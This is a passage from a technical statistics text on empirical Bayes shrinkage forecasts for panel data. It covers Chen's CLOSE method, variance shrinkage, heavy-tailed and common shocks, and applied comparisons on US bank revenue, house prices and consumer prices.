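The maximum-likelihood repair assumes that the λ_i have the same distribution at every noise level. Jiafeng Chen's *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2026) calls this assumption precision independence and shows that it fails in the Opportunity Atlas, a data set on how children from each US census tract fare as adults. One of its measures is the probability that a Black child from a low-income family reaches the top fifth of the income distribution. Tracts with many low-income Black households have larger samples and so more precise estimates, but they also tend to be poorer and offer less mobility. Tracts with noisy estimates therefore tend to have higher true mobility.

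Suppose that in the two-variance panel the precise banks stay as they were, but the noisy banks have a mean λ_i of 2 instead of 0. The unit effects across all banks then have mean 1 and variance 2. If a precise bank and a noisy bank each have an estimate of 2, a common normal prior with that mean and variance gives them posterior means of 1.95 and 1.67. The correct values are 1.82 and 2.00, so the common prior reverses the banks' order.

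The result is worse if the forecaster weights each bank by 1/s_i² when estimating the prior, a common practice that is efficient under precision independence. The weighted mean is 0.18, because the precise banks get ten times the weight, and the weighted variance is 1.33. The noisy bank's posterior mean falls to 1.22. The average squared error in λ_i over the whole panel is 0.61, which is higher than the 0.55 for the raw estimates and the 0.30 for the correct posterior means.

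Chen gives a real example of such a reversal. A tract in East Richmond, California, had a raw estimate about five percentage points higher than one in Englewood, New Jersey. Tracts with standard errors like East Richmond's also had estimates about five points higher than tracts with standard errors like Englewood's. Both facts favour East Richmond, yet standard shrinkage ranked Englewood higher because it moved the noisier East Richmond estimate much further towards the overall mean.

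Chen's remedy, called CLOSE, lets the mean and spread of the unit effects depend on the noise:

λ_i = m(s_i) + d(s_i) × τ_i,

where τ_i has mean 0, variance 1 and the same distribution for all units. The forecaster first estimates m by a flexible regression of λ̂_i on s_i. A similar regression of the squared residuals on s_i, minus s_i², gives d². Then each estimate is standardised to (λ̂_i − m(s_i))/d(s_i), which has a noise standard deviation of s_i/d(s_i). The standardised effects no longer depend on the noise, so nonparametric maximum likelihood can estimate the distribution of τ_i. Posterior means of τ_i, scaled back, give those of λ_i.

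If τ_i is normal, the result is

λ̂_i − [s_i²/(d(s_i)² + s_i²)] × (λ̂_i − m(s_i)),

the linear shrinkage rule with its own centre and weight at each noise level. In the example it gives the right values of 1.82 and 2.00. Even when τ_i is not normal, this is the best rule that is linear in the estimate.

Chen tested CLOSE on simulated data based on 15 measures from the Opportunity Atlas. The simulation sorted tracts into twenty groups by standard error and allowed the shape of the distribution to differ between groups, so CLOSE's assumption did not hold exactly. CLOSE captured over 90 per cent of the oracle's improvement on the raw estimates, while standard methods captured about 70 per cent on average. These figures are for estimates adjusted for tract characteristics such as the poverty rate, which account for part of the link between noise and mobility.

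Without that adjustment, the methods differed more in an earlier draft by Chen (2022). The median share of the oracle's improvement over the raw estimates was 30 per cent for the normal prior, 51 per cent for maximum likelihood with a common prior, and 87 per cent for CLOSE. For one measure, the normal prior was worse than the raw estimates by 1.6 times the oracle's improvement. CLOSE with a normal τ_i captured 86 per cent, almost as much as the version with a flexible shape, so nearly all the benefit came from the mean and spread functions.

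Chen also compared how well the methods choose the top third of tracts in each of 20 large metropolitan areas, following a Seattle programme that helped families move to such places. Chen made two independent estimates for each tract, one by adding simulated noise to the original estimate and the other by subtracting a rescaled copy of that noise, then used one set to choose the tracts and the other to score them. For the median measure, switching from standard shrinkage to CLOSE gained 2.6 times as much as switching from raw estimates to standard shrinkage. The gain depends on how strongly noise predicts mobility, and CLOSE did very slightly worse for the measure used in Seattle, where that link is weak.

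Estimating m and d adds to the regret. Chen proves that if both have two derivatives, the regret per unit shrinks roughly like N^(−4/5), and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Under precision independence it can shrink almost as fast as 1/N. For a thousand banks the two rates are 0.004 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. If every bank has the same σ² and the same number of quarters, s_i² cannot predict anything and the extra step is unnecessary. The step matters when histories differ in length, since young banks may also differ from older ones in their λ_i.

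### Variances that are themselves estimates

A bank's shock variance is even harder to estimate than its λ_i. With four quarters, the estimate σ̂_i² uses only three independent deviations from the bank's mean. If every bank has σ² = 1, one in ten will have a σ̂_i² below 0.12 or above 2.60. If we treat these estimates as exact in the population with V = 1, a bank with λ̂_i = 2 gets a posterior mean of 1.94 at the lower value and 1.21 at the upper one. The correct value is 1.60.

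The variances need shrinkage too. In their 2024 tutorial, Koenker and Gu describe the approach of limma, a software package for genomics, which replaces each variance by

(v₀σ₀² + (T − 1)σ̂_i²)/(v₀ + T − 1).

Here σ₀² is a typical variance, and v₀ measures how closely the true variances cluster around it. The package estimates both from the cross-section. With σ₀² = 1 and v₀ = 9, the two extreme variances become 0.78 and 1.40, and the posterior means become 1.67 and 1.48.

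The limma model assumes that the variances are independent of the means. Gu and Koenker dropped this assumption in 2017 by estimating the joint distribution of λ_i and σ_i². For each bank, the posterior mean then averages over the pairs (λ, σ²) that could have produced both its average and its spread. Suppose half the banks have σ² = 0.4 and half have σ² = 4, which with four quarters gives the noise variances of 0.1 and 1 from the earlier panel, and all λ_i have mean 0 and variance 1. A bank with λ̂_i = 2 and σ̂_i² = 1 belongs to the noisy half with probability 0.61, so its posterior mean is

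0.39 × 1.82 + 0.61 × 1.00 = 1.32.

A forecaster who treated σ̂_i² = 1 as the true variance would compute 1.60. Chen points out that even with the joint approach, precision independence fails if the number of observations differs between units and predicts λ_i.

### Shocks that are not normal

Tweedie's formula relies on the noise being normal. For any noise density f, the slope of ln p at an estimate x is the average slope of ln f at the noise values of the units with that estimate. For normal noise e, the slope of ln f is −e/s², so multiplying the slope of ln p by s² gives the average noise with its sign reversed. For other distributions, the slope of ln f is not proportional to the noise. If the noise has heavy tails, ln f flattens out far from zero, so a very large shock produces only a moderate slope and the correction is too small.

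Liu and colleagues measured the consequences in their third simulation, which repeats the two-branch design with δ = 0.1 but uses non-normal shocks, still with variance 1. In the heavy-tailed case, a fifth of the shocks come from a normal distribution with variance 4 and the rest from one with variance 1/4. In the skewed case, one shock in nine comes from a normal distribution centred at 2 and the rest from one centred at −1/4, both with variance 1/2. The middle columns of the table give relative regret.

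| Predictor | Normal | Heavy-tailed | Skewed | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.12, 1.08, 1.10 |
| Selected mixture | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| Selected kernel | 0.22 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Single normal | 0.52 | 1.99 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Pooled | 0.78 | 2.56 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| Plug-in | 1.03 | 3.16 | 1.92 | 1.25 |

The last column shows that non-normal shocks barely change the mixture's error, even though its relative regret rises twentyfold in the heavy-tailed case. The plug-in's mean squared error is σ²(1 + 1/T) = 1.25 for any shocks with variance 1, and the relative regrets in a column share a divisor, so their ratios give the errors of the other predictors. Each feasible predictor has the same error in all three cases to within 0.005. Only the oracle improves, because it uses the shape of the shocks.

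The ranking still holds under the new shocks. The plug-in, pooled and single-normal forecasts are linear in the data, so their errors depend only on means, variances and covariances, which the new shocks leave unchanged. The estimates of ρ and σ² remain consistent for the same reason. The mixture's correction is nonlinear, but its main advantage here is that it identifies which branch a bank belongs to, and that requires only a roughly correct noise distribution. Averaging over four quarters helps because it brings the noise closer to normal. Kurtosis, a measure of tail thickness that is 3 for a normal distribution, is 9.75 for a single heavy-tailed shock but 4.7 for the average of four.

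The mixture also did best among the 5 per cent of units with the highest latest outcomes. In this group, its relative regret was 0.50 with heavy tails and 0.30 with skewed shocks, compared with 3.35 and 2.87 for the plug-in. The pooled predictor did worse than the plug-in, at 4.02 and 3.24, as it did with normal shocks.

The oracle's remaining advantage, about 5 per cent of mean squared error in the heavy-tailed case, comes partly from looking at the quarters separately. Suppose that after removing the carry-over a bank's four observations are 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 3.8. Tweedie's formula uses only their average, λ̂_i = 1.0. A forecaster who knew that a fifth of the shocks have variance 4 would conclude that the last quarter was one of them, give it a sixteenth of the weight of each of the others, and estimate about 0.14.

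Another repair keeps λ̂_i but changes the assumed noise. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, replace the normal curve in nonparametric maximum likelihood with curves that have heavier tails. They simulated 500 units with one observation each, of which about 90 per cent had an effect of 0 and the rest an effect of 3. When a fifth of the noise came from a normal distribution with three times the usual standard deviation, the mean squared error was 0.96 with the normal curve and 0.66 with one of the heavy-tailed curves, compared with 0.50 for the oracle. When the noise was normal, the errors were 0.35 with the normal curve and 0.42 with the heavy-tailed one. With one observation per unit, the heavy-tailed curve therefore gains much more when the noise has heavy tails than it loses when the noise is normal. It should gain less in a panel with four quarters, because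 averaging over the quarters already thins the tails.

The same note contains a separate repair for a wrong prior, which limits the expected error for any possible true effect. With a normal prior, it leads to the limited-translation rule of Efron and Morris. For a bank at the top of the list, the repair for a wrong prior shrinks the estimate less, because the bank may be truly exceptional, while the repair for heavy-tailed noise shrinks it more, because the bank may have had one exceptional shock. The individual quarters can help decide between them, since four high quarters are better evidence of an exceptional bank than one extremely high quarter.

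### Shocks that hit every unit

A recession lowers the revenue of most banks in the same quarter. Add a common shock f_t to the model:

Y_it = λ_i + ρY_i,t-1 + f_t + U_it.

The unit estimate becomes λ̂_i = λ_i + f̄ + Ū_i, where f̄ and Ū_i are the averages of the common and individual shocks over the T periods. If f_t is −2 in the last of four quarters and 0 in the others, then f̄ = −0.5, which lowers every estimate by 0.5. Across a thousand banks the Ū_i average about zero, but f̄ is the same for every bank and stays at −0.5.

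Tweedie's formula cannot correct for this. The density of the estimates moves left by 0.5 without changing shape, so each bank gets the same correction as before and its posterior mean is also 0.5 too low. If the next quarter is normal, the squared error rises by 0.25 per bank, five times the posterior mean's advantage over the plug-in when V = 1. The plug-in's error rises by the same amount, so shrinkage remains worthwhile, but the choice between the two matters less than the forecast of the common component.

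Common shocks matter most when forecasting the total for the banking system. Suppose the f_t are independent over time with mean zero and variance 0.2. Next quarter's f and the error from f̄ together have variance 0.2 + 0.2/4 = 0.25, so the average forecast error across banks has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The individual errors alone would give a standard deviation of only √(1.2/1000) ≈ 0.035, and adding more banks does not reduce the 0.5 that comes from the common shocks.

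The usual remedy is to include time effects, which in a wide panel amounts to subtracting each period's average across banks. This removes f_t from every equation. It should be done before estimating ρ, because a common shock also distorts the instrumental-variable estimate, however large N is. The forecaster then uses Tweedie's formula to predict each bank's distance from the average, and forecasts the average separately. The forecaster cannot separate the mean unit effect μ from f̄ using the panel alone, and so needs other information to forecast the average, such as a longer history of the industry's total revenue.

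Subtracting averages is not enough if banks differ in their exposure to the common shock. Suppose the exposures average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. After the subtraction, a shock of −2 in one of four quarters leaves an error in λ̂_i with variance (0.5 × 2/4)² = 0.0625, a quarter of the ordinary noise variance. A forecaster who ignores this error will mistake it for real differences between banks. If the common shock is observable, such as a change in unemployment, the general formula of Liu and colleagues includes it as a regressor with a separate coefficient for each bank. Factor models estimate unobserved common shocks and exposures from the panel, but with four quarters each bank's exposure would be estimated from four noisy observations.

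The general formula is also useful when a crisis raises the shock variance in one of the sampled quarters. Suppose the variance is 0.5 in three quarters and 4 in the last. The simple average of the four quarters has a noise variance of 0.34. Weighting each quarter by the inverse of its variance, as the formula does, reduces this to 0.16.

Chen notes more generally that when units are correlated, the posterior mean that ignores the correlation is still the best forecast among rules that use only a unit's own estimate and variance. But the theorems on how quickly an estimated rule approaches that benchmark no longer apply.

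### Unit effects that drift

Suppose that a bank's λ_i changes a little every quarter as managers leave or business lines close. Let it follow a random walk, so that each quarter adds an independent change with mean zero and variance q. The average of T past quarters then misses next quarter's λ_i for two reasons, noise and drift, and its expected squared error is

σ²/T + q(T + 1)(2T + 1)/(6T).

With more periods, the noise term shrinks but the drift term grows. For σ² = 1 and q = 0.05, the error is 0.34 with four quarters, 0.28 with eight and 0.41 with 20. Twenty quarters give a larger error than four, even though the drift has a standard deviation of only 0.22 per quarter. Without drift, the error with 20 quarters would be 0.05.

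Discounting old data is better than cutting them off. For this value of q, the best weights in a long sample give each quarter 0.8 times the weight of the next, and the error is 0.25, lower than with any fixed window. In a panel of four quarters, the best weights reduce the error by only 0.003 compared with a simple average, so discounting helps little in the short panels where shrinkage helps most. *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Fixed Effects in Linear Panel Data Models* shows how to choose the amount of shrinkage when unit effects change over time, without assuming a distribution for them.

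Drift is hard to detect in a short panel. If λ_i is constant, the values of Y_it − ρY_i,t-1 in any two quarters have covariance V across banks, however far apart the quarters are. With drift, neighbouring quarters are more closely related than distant ones. For q = 0.05, the covariance between quarters 3 and 4 exceeds that between quarters 1 and 4 by 0.10. With a thousand banks and V = 1 in the first quarter, the standard error of that difference is about 0.07, so a drift large enough to make 20 quarters of data worse than four could easily go unnoticed.

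## Forecast accuracy in applied panels

Bank revenue departs from the basic model in several of these ways. Quarterly accounts are seasonal and irregular, mergers change the banks, and the available years include a financial crisis. In their 2018 working paper, Liu and colleagues test whether shrinkage still improves the forecasts, using the regulatory filings of US bank holding companies from 2002 to 2014. They forecast pre-provision net revenue, a bank's income before it sets money aside for bad loans, as an annualised percentage of its assets. They also forecast bank revenue in their 2020 article, but the quarterly figures below come from the 2018 version and the annual ones from the 2017 draft.

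### Quarterly bank revenue

Each sample contains T quarters for estimation, one earlier quarter for starting values, and one later quarter for testing the forecasts. Each has 613 to 920 banks. T ranges from 4 to 10, and with T = 6 there are 45 overlapping samples. Liu and colleagues kept only banks with complete data and removed outliers, so the shocks are probably closer to normal than those a supervisor would see.

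They compared the plug-in and pooled predictors with two posterior-mean predictors, one using a kernel density and the other a mixture of normals. The first of their three models has a separate intercept for each bank and a common ρ. The second adds the unemployment rate, and the third also adds the federal funds rate and an interest rate spread, each with its own coefficient for every bank. The forecasts use the actual values of these variables in the forecast quarter, so the errors measure how well each method estimates the banks' coefficients and exclude any error in forecasting the economy.

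In the model with only an intercept, the plug-in predictor was generally more accurate than the pooled one. The pooled predictor was more accurate in the model with three macroeconomic variables, and in the unemployment model when T was 4. This agrees with the risk formulas, since each additional coefficient adds noise to the plug-in forecast. In the unemployment model with six or more quarters, the plug-in predictor was more accurate than the pooled one in a third to a half of the samples.

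In most samples the posterior mean was at least as accurate as the better of the two simple predictors. The table shows results for three quarters from the unemployment model with T = 6, using a mixture of normals to compute the correction.

| Quarter | Posterior mean, error relative to plug-in | Pooled, error relative to plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| 2007:Q1 | 8% higher | 38% higher |
| 2009:Q1 | 40% lower | 39% lower |
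| 2012:Q1 | 24% lower | 10% lower |

The plug-in and pooled forecasts are limiting cases of the posterior mean, and the density estimated from each sample determines which one it resembles more. The posterior mean therefore tends to follow the better of the two. When each bank has several coefficients, the correction can also keep the differences in the banks' levels while removing most of the differences in their responses to unemployment. This is probably why the posterior mean did better than both forecasts in 2012:Q1.

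The posterior-mean and pooled predictors had nearly the same error in 2009:Q1, but their forecasts differed because the pooled regression had a much higher ρ̂. Part of their advantage over the plug-in predictor came from some banks whose plug-in forecasts were very far off, so the improvement for a typical bank was less than 40 per cent.

In 2007:Q1 the posterior mean was more accurate than the plug-in for 317 of the 727 banks, and more accurate than the pooled predictor for 440. Its 8 per cent disadvantage against the plug-in could be partly due to chance. If the two forecasts typically differ by half a standard deviation of the shocks and the banks are independent, the standard error of the difference in mean squared error is about 4 per cent of σ². It is larger if a common shock affects all the banks.

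Shrinkage helped most around the financial crisis. In the model with only an intercept, it improved considerably on the plug-in for forecasts made between 2007:Q3 and 2009:Q2. In the models with macroeconomic variables, it did not improve on the plug-in in 2007:Q3 but improved on it a great deal around 2008. The pattern was similar for banks that were losing money when the forecast was made.

The kernel and the mixture performed about equally well in the intercept-only model, where the density has two dimensions. Liu and colleagues report only the mixture's results for the larger models, where the kernel's forecasts were erratic in some samples.

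### Why the plug-in forecast failed in 2009

For the longest samples, with T = 10, Liu and colleagues give the mean squared errors themselves.

| Model and forecast quarter | Posterior mean | Pooled | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 2009:Q1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Three macroeconomic variables, 2009:Q1 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 1.29 |
| Unemployment, 2011:Q1 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

In the first row, the posterior mean's typical error is 0.5% of assets and the plug-in's is 0.9%. For a bank with $10 billion in assets, these are errors of $50 million and $90 million in annualised revenue.

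The formula for the noise in a forecast with one regressor explains most of the difference between the two unemployment rows. US unemployment averaged about 5.1 per cent over the ten quarters before 2009:Q1, with an average squared deviation of 0.58. In 2009:Q1 it was 8.3 per cent. Estimation error therefore adds

(σ²/10) × [1 + (8.3 − 5.1)²/0.58] ≈ 1.9σ²

to the plug-in's risk, for a total of 2.9σ². The plug-in's actual error was 3.2 times the posterior mean's. Before 2011:Q1, unemployment had averaged 8.8 per cent, and it was 9.0 in the forecast quarter. The formula then gives a total of only 1.1σ², and the actual errors were 0.23 and 0.22.

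The posterior mean in these three rows uses a normal prior. When Liu and colleagues selected the number of mixture components from the data, they usually got one, so they fitted a normal prior directly and assumed that a bank's coefficients were uncorrelated. The gains with T = 10 therefore come from linear shrinkage and are not evidence that a flexible density helps with real banks.

Adding the federal funds rate and the spread made every predictor, including the pooled one, less accurate in 2009:Q1. A pooled regression uses thousands of observations, but every bank faces the same interest rates, so the sample contains only ten values of each macroeconomic variable. Adding more banks would not have helped separate the effects of three variables that moved together for ten quarters.

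### Annual bank revenue

Liu and colleagues obtained a different ranking in their 2017 draft, where they averaged the quarterly data by year to remove the seasonal pattern. The samples have 460 to 725 banks and three to eleven years of data, and the model has only a bank-specific intercept and a common ρ. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Predictor | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 | T = 9 | T = 11 |
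|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Posterior mean, normal density | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Posterior mean, kernel density | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Plug-in | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The pooled predictor has the lowest or joint lowest error in every column, although it beats the posterior mean with a normal density by at most 0.03. The errors fall from left to right partly because the columns cover different years. The first averages over nine forecast years and the last contains only one.

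The estimated variance of the unit effects explains why pooling did so well. With T = 5, the estimate of Ω, the variance of λ_i among banks with the same starting value, was practically zero for every sample ending between 2007 and 2010. When Ω is zero, the posterior mean gives all banks with the same starting value the same intercept, which is nearly a pooled forecast. For the samples ending in 2011, 2012 and 2013, the estimates of Ω were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.09. With shock variances between 0.53 and 0.58, the posterior mean puts weights of 0.38, 0.60 and 0.44 on each bank's own estimate.

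Pooling was less accurate for the banks in the worst condition. For banks whose latest revenue was −3 per cent of assets or lower, Liu and colleagues reported mean squared errors of 1.69 for the posterior mean, 1.80 for the pooled predictor and 2.16 for the plug-in, averaged over all the five-year samples.

In the shortest samples, the estimate of ρ mattered more than shrinkage. When Liu and colleagues estimated ρ by the generalised method of moments, the posterior mean with a normal density had an error of 1.08 at T = 3, compared with 0.90 for the plug-in predictor that used the quasi-maximum likelihood estimate. The kernel predictor's errors at T = 3 and T = 5 are consistent with the simulations, where its correction was unreliable for extreme estimates. In one of the annual samples, the kernel and normal corrections were similar for estimates between −1 and 1 per cent, but the kernel correction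 was erratic outside that range.

In the longest sample, fixed-effects least squares had an error of 0.42, lower than any figure in the table's last column. This result comes from a single forecast year, so it is weak evidence for the method. At T = 3, the method's error was 0.91.

The annual results are consistent with the theory, since pooling is the best method when the units hardly differ. They also show that estimating a variance close to zero can make forecasts slightly less accurate. At T = 3 the loss relative to pooling was 4 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the plug-in predictor.

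### Forecasts for a stress scenario

Bank stress tests require forecasts for conditions that have not occurred. Liu and colleagues therefore raised unemployment five percentage points above its actual level, the increase in the Federal Reserve's severely adverse scenario for 2016, and recalculated the forecasts with T = 10. The three predictors' forecasts for 2009:Q1 differed greatly.

The plug-in predicted that revenue would rise at a third of the banks and fall at the rest, with losses as large as 10 per cent of assets. Much of this variation must be noise. If σ² is about 0.25, the noise in a bank's estimated response to one point of unemployment has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points of assets, so the noise in the predicted effect of five points has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The pooled predictor implied almost no effect at any bank. The posterior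 mean implied that 93 per cent of banks would lose revenue, by 1 to 2 per cent of assets.

Liu and colleagues prefer the posterior mean because it had the lowest error under the actual conditions. That evidence is indirect, since nobody observed the stressed outcome. The estimated effect also depends heavily on the sample. For 2011:Q1 the posterior mean implied a fall in revenue at 68 per cent of the banks, but only a very small one. In the 2017 draft, with annual data and T = 5, the estimated effect of higher unemployment on revenue was slightly positive.

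Shrinkage reduces the spurious differences between banks' estimated responses, but it moves them towards an average that the data determine poorly. Only a longer history, with more than one recession, would show whether that average is near zero or near −2.

### House prices and consumer prices

Pesaran and colleagues compare more methods on panels with much longer histories. Their first panel covers quarterly growth in inflation-adjusted house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas. The model predicts each area's growth from its previous value and the previous averages for areas within 100 miles, the region and the country. The forecasts cover 128 quarters from 1991 to 2023. The second panel covers monthly inflation in up to 187 categories of the US consumer price index, with up to 599 forecasts per category since 1973. In both panels, they re-estimate the models for every forecast using the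 latest 60 observations.

The comparison is between seven panel methods and separate least-squares forecasts for each unit. The fixed-effects and random-effects methods let only the intercept differ between units. The empirical Bayes method, which follows Hsiao, Pesaran and Tahmiscioglu (1999), shrinks all the coefficients under a normal prior. None of the methods uses a flexible density, so the comparison tests linear shrinkage. The table omits a combination of individual and fixed-effects forecasts.

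| Method | House prices: error ratio | Better than individual | Worst of all | Consumer prices: error ratio | Better than individual | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | – | 57% | 1 | – | 44% |
| Pooled | 0.92 | 61% | 16% | 0.88 | 44% | 40% |
| Random effects | 0.92 | 62% | 0.3% | 0.88 | 51% | 0% |
| Fixed effects | 0.94 | 59% | 25% | 0.88 | 51% | 17% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 0.3% | 0.89 | 98% | 0% |
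| Combination, one weight | 0.92 | 94% | 0% | 0.93 | 73% | 0% |
| Combination, separate weights | 0.92 | 94% | 0.6% | 0.90 | 97% | 0% |

The error ratio is a method's mean squared error, averaged over units, divided by that of the individual forecasts. The other columns give the share of areas or price categories for which the method was more accurate than the individual forecast, and the share for which it was the least accurate of all.

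Gains of about 10 per cent are large for 60 observations per unit, but the models have many coefficients. The house price model has an intercept and four regressors. For independent normal regressors, the formula for the average inflation gives

1/60 + (61/60) × 4/54 = 0.092,

so removing all the estimation noise would lower the mean squared error by 8 per cent. The consumer price model has six regressors, which are the category's inflation 1, 2 and 12 months earlier, the main common component of all the categories, and two financial variables. The same calculation gives 12 per cent. The actual gains from empirical Bayes were 10 and 11 per cent. The calculation ignores any real differences in the coefficients, and regressors that move together or shocks with heavy tails can make the noise larger than in the formula. It still suggests that most of the improvement came from removing estimation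 noise.

For consumer prices, the pooled forecast has the lowest average error, yet it is worse than the individual forecast for most categories and the worst of all the methods for 40 per cent of them. This can happen because volatile categories have large squared errors, so improvements there count most in the average. A forecaster interested in overall inflation would therefore choose differently from one who needs every category. Empirical Bayes has a slightly higher average error than pooling, 0.89 against 0.88, but is never the worst.

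Pesaran and colleagues also used the Diebold-Mariano test to check whether the difference in squared errors was statistically significant for each unit. Empirical Bayes was significantly more accurate than the individual forecast for 209 metropolitan areas and significantly less accurate for two. For consumer prices, it was significantly more accurate for 134 categories and significantly less accurate for none. The pooled forecast was significantly more accurate for 35 price categories and significantly less accurate for 60.

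The gains depend on the regressors in the forecast period. When a unit's predicted value was close to its average in the estimation sample, the error of the pooled house price forecasts was 16 per cent higher than that of the individual forecasts, while the error of the empirical Bayes forecasts was 4 or 5 per cent lower. In these periods the individual forecast was the most accurate for 27 per cent of the areas, compared with 1 per cent over the full test period.

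The empirical Bayes method in this comparison shrinks less than the posterior mean would. It uses the variance of the individual estimates across units as the variance of the prior, without subtracting the noise. In the intercept-only model the weight on the unit's own estimate is then

(V + s²)/(V + 2s²)

instead of V/(V + s²). If the units are identical, the weight is one half, although it should be zero. In the running example with V = 0.1, it is 0.58 instead of 0.29, and the squared error in λ_i is 0.102, compared with 0.071 for the posterior mean and 0.25 for the plug-in. The method therefore keeps more than 80 per cent of the possible gain. Because its weight always lies between the best weight and 1, its expected error in this model is always below the plug-in's.

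### Combining individual and pooled forecasts

A forecaster can also leave the coefficients alone and average the forecasts:

Ŷ* = ω × individual forecast + (1 − ω) × pooled forecast.

Pesaran and colleagues derive the weight that minimises the average squared error. If the regressors are independent of the shocks, it is

ω* = Δ/(Δ + h/T),

where h/T is the extra error of the individual forecasts from estimation noise and Δ is the extra error of the pooled forecasts from ignoring the units' differences. In the intercept-only model, h/T is s² and Δ is V, so ω* = V/(V + s²). Combining the two forecasts is then the same as linear shrinkage.

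With several coefficients, combination and shrinkage give different forecasts, because combination applies one weight to the whole forecast and shrinkage can treat each coefficient differently. In the example where unemployment was 4, 5, 6 and 7 per cent, the banks' levels have variance 1 and their slopes have variance 0.1. When unemployment rises to 8 per cent, the extra error is 1.5 for the individual forecast and 1.625 for the pooled one, so their risks are 2.50 and 2.63. The best combination puts a weight of 0.52 on the individual forecast and has a risk of 1.78, compared with 1.62 for the posterior mean. The best weight also changes with the regressors. It is 0.8 at 5.5 per cent unemployment, and a forecaster who kept that weight at 8 per cent would have a risk of 2.03.

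If the regressors include past outcomes, the errors of the individual and pooled forecasts are correlated, and ω* needs a further term that depends on the bias of each unit's least-squares estimates. Pesaran and colleagues estimate this bias by splitting each unit's history in two. The bias is roughly proportional to 1/T, so it is about twice as large in each half as in the full sample. Subtracting the full-sample estimate from the average of the two half-sample estimates therefore gives an estimate of the full-sample bias. This is practical with 60 observations, but with six quarters each half has only three, which is too few for a model with an intercept, a slope and a lagged outcome.

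The combinations did about as well as empirical Bayes in the house price panel. In the consumer price panel, empirical Bayes was more accurate than the combination with one weight and about as accurate as the one with separate weights. In simulations with 100 units whose coefficients differed strongly, and with regressors one standard deviation from their means, the combination with separate weights had a lower mean squared error than the individual forecasts, by 21 per cent with 20 periods, 4 per cent with 50 and less than 1 per cent with 100. Empirical Bayes lowered the error by 12, 2 and less than 1 per cent. The pooled forecasts were 5 per cent worse than the individual ones with 20 periods and 57 per cent worse with 100.

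Pesaran and colleagues describe combinations and Bayesian methods as insurance against poor forecasts. The main argument for them is that a forecaster rarely knows which simple method will fail. A forecaster who did know would sometimes do better with a simple method. In simulations where only the intercepts differed, random effects had the lowest error in short panels when the regressors were away from their means.

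### Earnings, migration and batting averages

Evidence from other panels is more limited, and most of it concerns estimated priors or simple shrinkage. In the earnings panel of Song and colleagues, posterior means based on an estimated joint prior for each worker's four parameters cut the variance of the prediction errors by about a fifth. Koenker and Gu have applied empirical Bayes methods to earnings and baseball. Their version of Tweedie's formula uses a nonparametric maximum-likelihood prior, but Liu and colleagues point out that Koenker and Gu were mainly interested in estimating the coefficients, not in forecasting.

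Two other comparisons favour methods between the plug-in and pooled extremes. Liu and colleagues report that in Kapinos and Mitnik's (2016) forecasts of US bank revenue, separate regressions for each bank did poorly and regressions that grouped similar banks did better. According to Pesaran and colleagues, Brückner and Siliverstovs (2006) found that fixed-effects and shrinkage estimators forecast migration best.

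In Efron and Morris's baseball data, the James–Stein rule, a form of linear shrinkage, predicted 18 players' batting averages for the rest of the season with less than a third of the squared error of the plug-in predictor, their early-season averages. Predicting the group's early average of .265 for every player would have had a squared error only about 14 per cent higher than the James–Stein rule's. With 45 at-bats each, the noise in the players' early averages was several times larger than the real differences between them, so pooling alone removed most of the plug-in's error.

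### Testing whether to pool

Economists have traditionally decided whether to pool by testing whether all units have the same coefficients. In a wide panel, such a test detects differences that are too small to matter for forecasting. With 1,000 units, V = 0.05 and s² = 0.25, the standard error of the estimated V is about 0.013, so a test would firmly reject equal intercepts. Yet the pooled forecast with known ρ has a risk of 1.05, compared with 1.25 for the plug-in forecast.

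Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, replace this test with a confidence interval for the difference in forecast error itself. They show that the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus that of the pooled forecasts is

E₁ − E₂ − E₃.

E₁ is the extra error from noise in the individual estimates, E₂ the squared bias from pooling units that differ, and E₃ the noise in the pooled estimate. In the intercept-only model these are s², V and s²/N. With V = 0.1 and 1,000 units, the difference E₁ − E₂ − E₃ is 0.15, so pooling is better. When this difference is estimated, pooling is better if the whole interval lies above zero, and separate forecasts are better if it lies below. If the interval includes zero, the data are not enough to tell which is better.

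Kutta and colleagues focus on panels where it is difficult to choose between pooled and individual estimates. They assume that the units' coefficients differ by no more than a multiple of 1/√T, so that the squared bias from pooling and the variance of the individual estimates shrink at the same rate as the panel gets longer. The posterior mean also improves most on both methods in these panels, since its advantage over the better one is largest when V = s². A forecaster whose interval includes zero therefore has a good reason to use the posterior mean instead of either method.

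Which method forecasts better can depend on the regressor values the forecaster chooses for the comparison. In the unemployment example, separate forecasts are better at 5.5 per cent unemployment, with an extra error of 0.25 against 1 for the pooled forecast. At 10 per cent, the pooled forecast is better, with an extra error of 3.0 against 4.3 for separate forecasts. A bank supervisor using the same panel could therefore prefer one method for a normal quarter and the other for a stress scenario.

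The coefficients can be fixed numbers. In earlier work on this comparison, Pesaran and colleagues assumed that the coefficients were random draws. The errors can have any distribution with enough finite moments and can be correlated over time and between neighbouring units. The interval is valid when both N and T are large, and N may exceed T as long as it grows more slowly than T².

These conditions exclude the bank panels, where T = 6, so T² is 36, while N is several hundred. Kutta and colleagues also assume that the regressors are independent of all the errors, which rules out a lagged outcome. The house price panel is long enough, with 362 areas and 60 quarters, but its model includes a lagged outcome, each area's previous growth.

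Even in a short dynamic panel, a forecaster can compare the variance of the λ̂_i with s², or hold out the last period and compare the predictors' squared errors. A single held-out period is risky to rely on when a common shock affects all the units. In the bank panel, pooling had an error 38 per cent higher than the plug-in's in 2007:Q1 and 39 per cent lower two years later, even though each quarter contained several hundred banks.
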